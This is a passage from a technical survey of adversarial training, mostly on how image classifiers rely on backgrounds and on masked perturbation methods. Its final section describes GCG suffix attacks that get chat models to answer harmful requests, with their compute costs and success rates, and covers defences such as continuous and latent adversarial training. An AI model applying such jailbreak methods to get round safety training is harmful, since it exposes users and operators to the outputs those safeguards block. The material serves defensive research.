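Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, were similar. In 95% of its training images, the scene matches the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi retrained only the final layer of each network on this dataset. All ten networks trained with ℓ2 attacks, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks, lost more accuracy on mismatched scenes than the standard networks did.

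Lower overall accuracy may explain part of the larger gaps. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 classified 56.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. Less accurate networks can have larger gaps even without adversarial training. Of the five ordinary networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the least accurate had the largest gap, 13.6 points.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi addressed this by dividing accuracy on each of two other datasets by accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNet-C, which adds noise or blur to the whole image, the ratio was about the same for standard and adversarially trained networks. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. A general weakness on unfamiliar images would have lowered both ratios. However, ObjectNet also varies the rotation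 of objects and the camera angle, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 attacks with large radii and mixed for the ℓ∞ attacks that most training methods in earlier sections use. In some tests on a wider ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background. The linear model can explain why a network trained with ℓ∞ attacks would not use a spurious feature, but not why it would rely on one less than a network trained normally.

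### Why spurious features can raise robust accuracy

A spurious feature can make a network more robust as long as the feature still predicts the label in the test images. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed this by tinting CIFAR-10 images red for five of the classes and green for the other five, but they tinted a small share of the images the opposite way. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual attack radius of 8/255.

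They trained networks on these images without an attack. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were, both on clean images and under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images. A network can therefore get higher robust accuracy on ordinary test images by using the background, and AutoAttack would not reveal this because it leaves the background recognisable.

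Changing the training data reduces reliance on backgrounds more than changing the attack does. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce the background gap, while training on MIXED-RAND nearly closed it. This agrees with an earlier finding, cited in *Corner Cases* (2025), that reliance on spurious features depends more on the data than on the training method. The MIXED-RAND network was less accurate on the original images, where backgrounds help.

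### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared the two parts of an image by adding noise to one at a time. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn outline of each object. If a_fg is a network's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, then

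relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. A score of zero means both kinds of noise reduce accuracy equally.

ResNets trained with ℓ2 attacks scored lowest of all the groups tested, well below standard ResNets. They also lost much of their accuracy when the background was plain grey. Every network reached at least 90% accuracy on unaltered RIVAL10 images after its final layer was retrained, so low overall accuracy is a less plausible explanation for this result than for the ImageNet-9 gaps.

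The effect of the radius is less clear. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that it hardly changed the score, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi later found that the score fell as the ℓ2 radius grew. ℓ∞ training also lowered the score on RIVAL10, but it did not reduce sensitivity to core regions on a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 classes than between ten, so a small perturbation is enough to make one background resemble another. This would fit the role of scale in the linear model, but they did not test it separately.

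### Training on inverse adversarial examples

Some training methods also use inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to lower the loss and so raise the network's confidence in the correct class. One such method, UIAT, trains the network to give similar outputs for the attacked image and the inverse example, using the output for the inverse example as a target.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, argue that some of this confidence comes from the background. They drew attention maps for images from ten ImageNet classes using Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to estimate how much each image region contributed to a prediction. As they strengthened the inverse perturbation, a UIAT network's attention overlapped increasingly with the background, much more than an ordinary adversarially trained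 network's did, while its overlap with the foreground was no better.

The DHAT correction estimates the background's contribution to the inverse example's scores by blanking out the high-attention regions and running the rest through the network. It then subtracts the resulting scores from those of the full inverse example. Suppose the full inverse example scores 6 for "sheep" and 2 for "dog", and the background alone scores 4 and 1. The corrected scores are 2 and 1, and the target probability for "sheep" drops from 98% to 73%. The network then learns to match this target on the attacked image. A second loss term discourages scores that resemble those of the background alone.

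In their follow-up paper, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting the whole background score is too crude. When they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for some classes and rose for others. Their method, HICAT, multiplies the background score by a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network estimates for each image.

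The next table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10, at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The robust gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, robust gap | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack | ImageNet, robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 7.92 | 62.64% | 40.18% | 14.68 |
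| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 3.51 | 65.90% | 41.70% | 9.53 |
| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 2.86 | 67.12% | 42.85% | 8.72 |

DHAT took about 1% longer per epoch than UIAT on CIFAR-10, so the gain of about one point needs little extra compute. Both DHAT and HICAT improved clean and robust accuracy together, which adversarial training methods rarely do.

The evidence that attacks on the whole image work by reducing reliance on the background is weaker. Zhang, Weng and colleagues treat the robust gap as a measure of spurious correlations, but the gap would also shrink if a method reduced overfitting in some other way. When they measure attention, they define the background as the regions with low activation, without using an outline of the object. A rise in "background" attention may therefore mean only that attention has spread to regions the network previously used less, some of which may belong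 to the object.

Attention maps can also miss real differences between networks. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the hand-drawn outlines on RIVAL10. They found a similar overlap for all types of network, even though the noise tests had shown large differences in sensitivity. Measuring the background gap of UIAT, DHAT and HICAT networks on ImageNet-9 would be a better test of the explanation.

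HICAT's weights have another problem. To train the small network that estimates them, Luo and colleagues compare a classifier's confidence in the correct class on the full image with its confidence on the background alone. If confidence is higher on the full image, they treat the background as helpful or neutral and subtract little or nothing. But a recognisable object will usually raise confidence whether its background is helpful or misleading, so the comparison mainly shows whether the object adds anything to the background. HICAT's higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it can tell helpful backgrounds from misleading ones.

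## Attacks confined to part of an image

Training on whole-image attacks can make a network rely more on backgrounds, although *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples at small attack radii. Someone who knows which parts of the training images are irrelevant can attack only those parts, which makes them less useful to the network.

### The masked objective

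A mask m has one entry for every colour value in the image. The entry is 1 if the attack may change that value and 0 if it may not. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask entry by entry, written ⊙, changes the training objective to

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + m ⊙ δ, y) ]

A mask of all ones gives ordinary adversarial training, and a mask of all zeros gives standard training. The only change to PGD is to multiply the perturbation by the mask m after each step.

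A linear classifier with two features shows what the mask does. Suppose the object and background features both equal the label y, which is +1 or −1, and ε is 0.25. The table gives the worst-case margin for three choices of weights, each with a margin of 2 on clean images.

| Weights (object, background) | Whole-image attack | Background-only attack | Object-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
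| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| (0, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Under a whole-image attack, all three classifiers are equally good. Under a background-only attack, the margin is largest when all the weight is on the object, so training moves weight onto the object. Training against an object-only attack moves weight to the background.

If the attack has a budget of ε_o for the object and ε_b for the background, and neither weight is negative, then

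worst-case margin = (1 − ε_o) · w_o + (1 − ε_b) · w_b

With ε_b = 0.25, each unit of background weight still adds 0.75 to the margin. If training limits the overall length of the weight vector, as weight decay roughly does, the best object and background weights under a background-only attack are in the ratio 1 to 0.75, so the background keeps 36% of the squared weight. The best background weight reaches zero only when ε_b is at least 1, which is enough to cancel the background feature completely. A masked attack with a small radius may therefore reduce reliance on the background without removing it.

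### Attacking only the background

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) first used such a mask to attack Inception v3. They used an automatic detector to draw a box around the object, set ε to zero inside it and ran PGD on the remaining pixels. On nine photographs, the network's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was never among its top ten guesses. The attack changed about half the pixels.

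They then trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using PGD with 100 steps and ε = 0.3. If the pixel scale ran from 0 to 1, this ε is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. They protected the middle of every image instead of locating each object. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss of the CIFAR-10 networks, which would be 2.30 for uniform guessing.

| Training images | Clean images | Whole-image attack | Background attack |
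|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Attacked everywhere | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Attacked outside the middle | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Background-only training avoided the higher clean loss of ordinary adversarial training, but it gave almost no protection against attacks on the whole image. The linear example doesn't show this weakness because its two features are equally robust. Real objects have both robust and fragile features, and training that never attacks the object doesn't penalize the network for relying on the fragile ones.

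On MNIST, the background-trained network had a loss of 0.55 under the whole-image attack, compared with 0.27 for the network trained on that attack and 68.19 for the undefended network. The protected middle may have covered less of the digits than of the CIFAR-10 objects, but Rothberg and colleagues do not give its size. They also did not test their networks on swapped backgrounds, so their results show that the networks became less sensitive to small changes outside the middle, but not that the networks stopped using the background to identify the object.

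### Training with human masks of irrelevant regions

Background-only attacks are more useful when the aim is to stop a network from using a known shortcut. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, assume that a person has marked the irrelevant region of each training image, such as a hospital tag on a chest X-ray. With m as the map of that region, they minimise

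L(θ, x, y) + a · max over δ in S of L(θ, x + m ⊙ δ, y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the constant a sets how much the attacked image counts.

Earlier methods penalised the network's gradient in the marked region, usually by adding a multiple of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf‖², where f is the network's output. This makes the output insensitive to changes in the region at the training images, but not necessarily a short distance away from them. Heo and colleagues showed this on data with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. With the penalty, the decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature close to each training point, but it curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay smooths the whole network and so also weakens its response to relevant features.

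They approximated the inner maximisation in three ways:

- Avg-Ex adds Gaussian noise to the marked region and averages the loss over several random draws.
- PGD-Ex runs seven PGD steps within the region.
- IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which calculates an upper bound on the loss instead of searching for a harmful perturbation.

Interval bound propagation computes the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a comes from the object and is fixed at 1, and b comes from the background and ranges from 0.75 to 1.25. The unit's output then lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The method carries these ranges through every layer to the class scores. It then computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

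The interval method overestimates the loss because it treats ranges as independent even when they depend on the same pixel, whereas noise and PGD can underestimate the loss by missing the worst perturbation. For example, a unit that subtracts one copy of b from another always outputs zero, but the interval method gives it a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Such errors accumulate with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

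### Why the search has to be thorough

Heo and colleagues prove a bound for Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, with one relevant and one irrelevant input. After robust training, a change in the irrelevant input changes the output by at most

2 · C · s · d · F

Here s measures how quickly the fitted function can vary, d is the largest distance along the irrelevant input between a possible input and its nearest training example, and F is the largest output. C, which depends on the attack, is the largest distance along the irrelevant input between a possible input and the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss. If training achieved a low loss everywhere, C is zero and the output cannot depend on the irrelevant input.

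For the gradient penalty, the lower bound on the change is also proportional to s. The only remedy there is a smoother function, whereas robust training can reduce C. The proof does not cover deep networks, but it shows why the quality of the inner search matters. If a weak search leaves gaps, the network can keep using the irrelevant feature.

A second result shows how this can happen when there are many irrelevant features. Each of D irrelevant features equals the target exactly, and the single relevant feature equals the target plus noise with variance 1/K. Training a linear model with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives these weights:

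- K/(D + K) for the relevant feature
- 1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature

With K = 10, a single irrelevant feature gets 9% of the weight, but 90 irrelevant features together get 90%. The noise in the 90 features is independent and mostly cancels when the model averages them, so the average still predicts the target well. A worst-case attack would push all 90 in the same direction, so the changes would not cancel. The failure therefore comes from substituting random noise for the worst-case attack. Heo and colleagues expect other approximate searches to run into similar difficulties when the irrelevant region is large.

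### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on one artificial and three real datasets:

- Decoy-MNIST places a handwritten digit beside a coloured patch that reveals the label. The two swap places at random, and in the test images the patch indicates a wrong label.
- The plant dataset contains healthy and diseased leaves photographed in a laboratory. Ordinary networks use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the test images have a uniform background.
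- ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. Half of the non-cancerous images show a colourful patch beside the lesion, and none of the cancerous ones do.
- Salient ImageNet marks relevant and irrelevant regions in ImageNet photographs. Heo and colleagues used six of its classes.

A network can rely on a shortcut and still have high average accuracy, so for the first three datasets they reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of images the network classifies least accurately. On ISIC, the groups are cancerous images, non-cancerous images with a patch and non-cancerous images without one. In the other two datasets, each class is a group. For Salient ImageNet, they reported relative core sensitivity, which is the relative foreground sensitivity from the previous section multiplied by 100. Higher values mean the network relies less on irrelevant regions.

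| Training method | Decoy-MNIST, worst group | Plant, worst group | ISIC, worst group | Salient ImageNet, core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Avg-Ex (noise) | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| IBP-Ex (intervals) | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
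| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

PGD-Ex scored higher than the gradient penalty on all four datasets, though on ISIC the difference was within the spread between runs. Random noise did much worse than PGD and gave no improvement over standard training on ISIC. It helped on the plant images, perhaps because their background features were so unstable that even noise disrupted them.

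The largest gain came from combining an attack with the gradient penalty on Decoy-MNIST, where half of every image is irrelevant. The networks' gradients suggest that this is because each method compensates for the other's weakness. The penalty alone made the network insensitive to the coloured patch but also much less sensitive to the digit. Interval training alone made the network far more sensitive to the digit than to the patch, but the gradient in the patch remained large.

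### Radius, steps and running time

Increasing the number of PGD steps from 7 to 25 did not improve these results. It made little difference on the plant images and made worst-group accuracy on ISIC less stable.

The radius had a much larger effect. On Decoy-MNIST, PGD-Ex reached a worst-group accuracy of 13.6% with ε = 0.1, 40.1% with ε = 1 and 52.8% with ε = 2. This increase agrees with the linear example, in which a feature remains useful until the attack can cancel it. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these radii is about three times the usual 8/255.

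PGD may leave dependence that worst-group accuracy does not reveal. Heo and colleagues replaced the colourful patch in the non-cancerous ISIC images with its average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD-Ex training, and from 98.5% to 81.6% after IBP-Ex training, although the two methods had almost the same worst-group accuracy. They attribute the difference to perturbations that PGD missed. But the standard deviation over three runs was about 17 points for both methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

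Their running times on ISIC, relative to standard training, were:

| Training method | Relative running time |
|---|---|
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 2.3 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 3.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 7.0 |

The interval method with the gradient penalty took half as long as PGD with the penalty and was about as effective, so it is the better choice for a small network on a limited budget. For larger networks, PGD is the practical option. Heo and colleagues mention a tenfold difference in running time between PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, which these measurements do not support.

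A follow-up combines the attack and the penalty in one term. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, add

λ · max over δ in S of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ δ)‖

to the loss, so the gradient in the marked region has to stay small throughout the ball of masked perturbations. They too compared random sampling, a PGD-style search and interval bounds. Worst-group accuracy on the plant images was 66.5% with random sampling, 79.2% with the PGD-style search and 82.3% with interval bounds. The order was the same on their version of Decoy-MNIST, but on ISIC random sampling did best, with 78.2%. A more thorough search usually helped, though not always.

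The PGD-style search also takes more compute than ordinary PGD. It looks for the point where the gradient changes most, so every step has to differentiate a gradient, as GradAlign does.

### Two opposite rules for setting the budget

Training for ordinary robustness can also use masks. Two recent methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by giving some pixels a smaller perturbation budget, but they make opposite choices about which pixels to restrict.

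*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART), which gives a smaller perturbation budget to pixels that matter little to the network. PART finds these pixels with Grad-CAM and lowers their ε from 8/255 to 7/255. The version in the main text is the one to implement, because the pseudocode in the appendix lowers ε for the important pixels instead.

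*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) describes SIP-AT, in which the attack cannot change the salient (important) pixels. The masks that mark these pixels come from people or from a trained network. Redgrave and Czajka want the network being trained to keep the object's fragile but useful features.

In the linear example, each rule's effect depends on which feature the mask marks as important. The table gives the worst-case margins when ε is 0.25 and PART lowers ε by an eighth for the less important feature.

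| Rule and feature marked important | All weight on the object | Equal weights | All weight on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART, object | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| PART, background | 1.56 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| SIP-AT, object | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| SIP-AT, background | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

PART slightly favours the feature that the network currently uses less. This corrects a network that relies on the background, but it pushes one that relies on the object towards the background, which is the opposite of what Zhang, Liu and colleagues intend. SIP-AT strongly favours whatever the mask marks as important. It is the same as a background-only attack when the masks mark the object accurately, but masks from a network that uses the background train the new network to use it too.

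Redgrave and Czajka compared human masks of bird photographs with masks computed from a network's gradients. The human masks covered only the bird, but some of the computed ones included other things, such as a hummingbird feeder.

### Results for PART

PART's gains are small and fairly consistent. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.58% to 83.42%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 41.63% to 41.74%. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 78.16% to 79.36% and AutoAttack accuracy from 45.05% to 45.97%. On the SVHN house numbers, it raised clean accuracy by two points, again with little change in robustness.

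PART's smaller average budget may account for some of its gain in clean accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not compare PART with training at a uniform radius slightly below 8/255, which would test this. In an earlier experiment, they held the total budget constant, giving one quarter of each image a radius of 6/255 and the rest 12/255. Moving the smaller radius from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.75% to 47.69%. The placement of the budget can therefore change accuracy by about one percentage point or more.

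They also present Grad-CAM maps that highlight the object more for PART networks. The linear example gives some reason to doubt that explanation, and Grad-CAM maps failed to show clear differences in background sensitivity on RIVAL10.

Additional attack steps brought almost nothing. Training PART with 60 PGD steps instead of 10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.74% to 41.91%.

### Results for SIP-AT

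Redgrave and Czajka trained every network with PGD at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at several radii. The test attacks could change every pixel, including those protected in training. The CIFAR masks came from the gradients of a WideResNet-34 that had already gone through ordinary adversarial training. The bird photographs came from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 species.

| Dataset and network | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
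|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 74.39% | 62.14% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 82.34% | 72.40% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PGD | 83.85% | 75.96% | 45.52% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 86.07% | 75.73% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | PGD | 57.39% | 44.17% | 17.23% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 63.93% | 46.74% | 13.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | PGD | 34.63% | 22.19% | 4.59% |
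| Birds, ResNet-50 | FAT | 53.19% | 35.26% | 5.60% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, human masks | 52.28% | 33.74% | 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, computed masks | 57.21% | 31.68% | 1.64% |

SIP-AT raised clean accuracy in every case, but its effect on robustness varied. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by almost seven points, but over an unusually weak baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured 41.63% after ordinary PGD training of the same architecture, well above SIP-AT's 35.10%. The masks may also have passed on some of what the larger WideResNet had learnt. On the WideResNet, where the baseline was stronger, SIP-AT lowered robust accuracy by nine points.

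That loss is expected when the training attack never changes the object's most important pixels, because the network keeps fragile features there that AutoAttack can exploit. At 2/255, the perturbations are too small for AutoAttack to do much damage, and SIP-AT did about as well as PGD training or better.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are the greater risk because people rarely notice them. When they asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered, the participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255 but detected more than 80% of those at 8/255. This difference matters only if someone looks at the images before a system acts on them.

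Friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, was slightly better than SIP-AT with human masks on all three measurements in the table for the bird photographs. The same was true with a DenseNet-121. FAT needs no masks and can save attack steps, so it is the better option for someone who mainly wants to recover clean accuracy on a small compute budget.

### Separate budgets for the object and the background

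An attack can also perturb the whole image but limit some parts more tightly than others. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, allow small changes to the object and much larger ones to the background, for example 4/255 and 20/255. They reason that viewers pay less attention to the background, so an attacker can alter it more without arousing suspicion. Each attack step splits the perturbation into object and background parts, updates and clips each with its own step size and budget, and then adds them together.

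In the linear example, budgets in the same proportion would be 0.25 for the object and 1.25 for the background. The worst-case margin is then 1.5 with all the weight on the object, 0.5 with equal weights and −0.5 with all the weight on the background. The attack can reverse the background feature, so the best background weight is zero. The network also has to withstand some changes to the object, which background-only training does not require.

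Tong and colleagues tested the idea on ten ImageNet classes, limiting the overall length of the perturbation to 2 on the object and 20 on the background. A network trained on ordinary whole-image attacks with a limit of 2 had less than 10% accuracy under this two-part attack. Training on the two-part attack raised that accuracy by up to 40 points, with a relatively small loss of clean accuracy. The resulting network was about as robust to ordinary PGD as the network trained on PGD, and about 20 points more accurate when PGD's limit exceeded 3.

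The test set had only 100 images, so these figures are rough. The tests also didn't include swapped backgrounds. Tong and colleagues show gradient images with sharper object edges and less background noise, which is weak evidence that the networks rely less on the background. Still, this is the only one of these masking rules that encourages the network both to ignore the background and to use the object robustly.

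The masks are needed only during training. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) instead removes the background entirely, so an attacker can't use those pixels, but the network then needs a mask for every new image. The paper assumes these masks are correct, so its results are an upper bound on the possible benefit. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker could target the program that produces the masks.

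### What masks cost

A mask does not reduce the compute for an attack step, which is still 2 units. The network still has to process the whole image to compute the loss, and the backward pass still has to go through every layer. After a few layers, most neurons combine information from the object and the background, so the program can't skip the computation for the object. The mask only sets some entries to zero at the end.

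Heo and colleagues' objective takes slightly more compute than ordinary PGD training, because each update uses both the clean and the attacked image. With seven steps, it takes 20 units instead of 17, or 6.7 times the compute of a standard update. The measured ratio on ISIC was lower, at 4.9, probably because the standard running time included fixed overheads.

The masks themselves can cost anything from almost nothing to more than the training:

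- Protecting the middle of every image is free, but it works only if the objects are centred.
- Heo and colleagues describe marking regions by hand as laborious. The work can be automated if the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise, like the coloured patches in ISIC. Salient ImageNet used neuron activation maps to help people mark regions in 52,521 images.
- PART's heatmaps increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 75 minutes to 131. By the unit count, one heatmap per image should add only about 1 unit to the 23 of a PGD-10 update, so much of the increase probably comes from the implementation. Updating the masks every ten epochs reduces the extra time.
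- SIP-AT's computed masks need only one gradient per image, but that gradient comes from a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Training a WideResNet-34 to obtain masks for a ResNet-18 takes far more compute than training the ResNet-18.

Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the training images could be enough to suppress a shortcut, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Storing the masks is rarely a problem. At 224 × 224 pixels and one bit per pixel, masks for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 8 GB, roughly a hundredth of the space needed to store perturbations.

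Anyone who has masks and cares only about backgrounds can replace the backgrounds in the training images instead of using an attack. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes earlier methods that do this. Some require a mask or a box around the object, while others estimate the object's position from class activation maps. Training on an image with a new background takes 3 units per update, compared with 23 for PGD-10. Similar training nearly closed the background gap on ImageNet-9, but replacing backgrounds doesn't teach a network to resist adversarial perturbations.

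It is not yet known whether a single masked step would be enough. PGD training used at least seven steps in PART and in the work of Rothberg, Heo, Tong, Redgrave and Czajka. The answer may depend on the mask's purpose, since suppressing a shortcut seems to require a large radius, where single-step attacks are least accurate.

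## Language models: the cost, strength and placement of training attacks

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only add, delete or replace whole tokens, whereas an attack on an image can change a single colour value slightly. Anyone using adversarial training on a language model therefore has to decide whether to attack the text itself or the numbers the model computes from it, as well as how long to run the attack.

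Most results below are attack success rates, where lower is better. For a classifier, this is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes it misclassify. For a chat model, it is usually the share of harmful requests that the attack gets it to answer.

### The compute for a search over tokens

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token additions to a text, so an attack cannot try them all. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, adds a short suffix and improves it one token at a time. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to these numbers predicts how replacing a token would change the loss. But a replacement changes the embedding by a large amount, so the prediction is unreliable, much as FGSM is at a large radius. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a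 shortlist, then runs the model on candidates from it to find the best one.

He and colleagues use a suffix of ten tokens and shortlist 256 replacements for each position, 2,560 in all. Each round tests 128 of these, chosen at random, and keeps the best. In the units of the first section, computing the gradient takes 2 units and testing the candidates takes 128, so one round uses as much compute as 65 PGD steps. Training on a new ten-round attack at every update would take over 400 times the compute of ordinary training.

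R2D2, an adversarial training method, saves compute by keeping a pool of earlier attacks and adding new ones in each round. In the version He and colleagues tested, searching for attacks still took more than 97% of the training compute. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based attacks on text take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 GPU-hours.

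### Attacking embeddings and activations

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δᵢ to each token's embedding, limits the length of each δᵢ to ε, and finds the perturbations with PGD. A ten-step attack takes 20 units, less than a sixth of one GCG round.

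CAT combines two losses. The first trains the model to prefer a safe response over a harmful one when an attack has perturbed the request. The second trains it on ordinary requests and answers, because a model trained only with the first loss might refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also introduce CAPO, a variant that doesn't need the ordinary requests.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's activations after a chosen layer. If h is the activations at that layer and F is the rest of the model, the objective is

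min over θ of E[ L(F(h), y) + λ · max over δ in S of L(F(h + δ), y) ]

where λ sets the weight of the attacked input. The backward pass of each attack step can stop at the attacked layer. If ρ is the fraction of layers after it, a step takes 1 + ρ units instead of 2. The forward pass could also start there, since the perturbation leaves earlier layers unchanged, but He and colleagues count it in full.

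Continuous attacks save compute because they don't have to produce text. *MixAT* (2025) notes that a perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token. Training may therefore teach the model to resist inputs that nobody can type. It may also miss text attacks, because replacing a token can move its embedding much farther than ε, and a suffix adds tokens that the perturbed request does not contain. In the image experiments, training and test attacks usually drew from the same set of perturbations. For continuous attacks on language models, the two sets differ, so only tests with text can show whether the robustness carries over.

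Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on continuous attacks, known as continuous adversarial training (CAT), can protect a language model against text attacks. The MixAT method adds some text attacks to the continuous ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT.

### A theory of continuous training

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for why robustness carries over. They study a simplified transformer whose input contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one new point to predict. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to r each. Up to constant factors, the error under attack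 is at most

(1 + M r²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound.

The theory doesn't cover the replacement of whole tokens, which is the main difficulty with text. Its attacker can change an example by any small amount, so the analysis explains only how robustness to perturbed embeddings protects against small changes to the input. The effect of ε may also be tiny in practice. Fu and Wang train real models with ε = 0.05, which makes ε⁴ about 0.000006. Unless the hidden constants are large, the effect matters only if σ_min is also around 0.05 or smaller.

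The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang create ER-CAT by adding a penalty on singular-value variance to CAT. In the table, utility is how often a judge model rates the model's answers higher than those of an older reference model, corrected for answer length.

| Model | GCG success, untrained | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Utility, untrained | Utility, CAT | Utility, ER-CAT |
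|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

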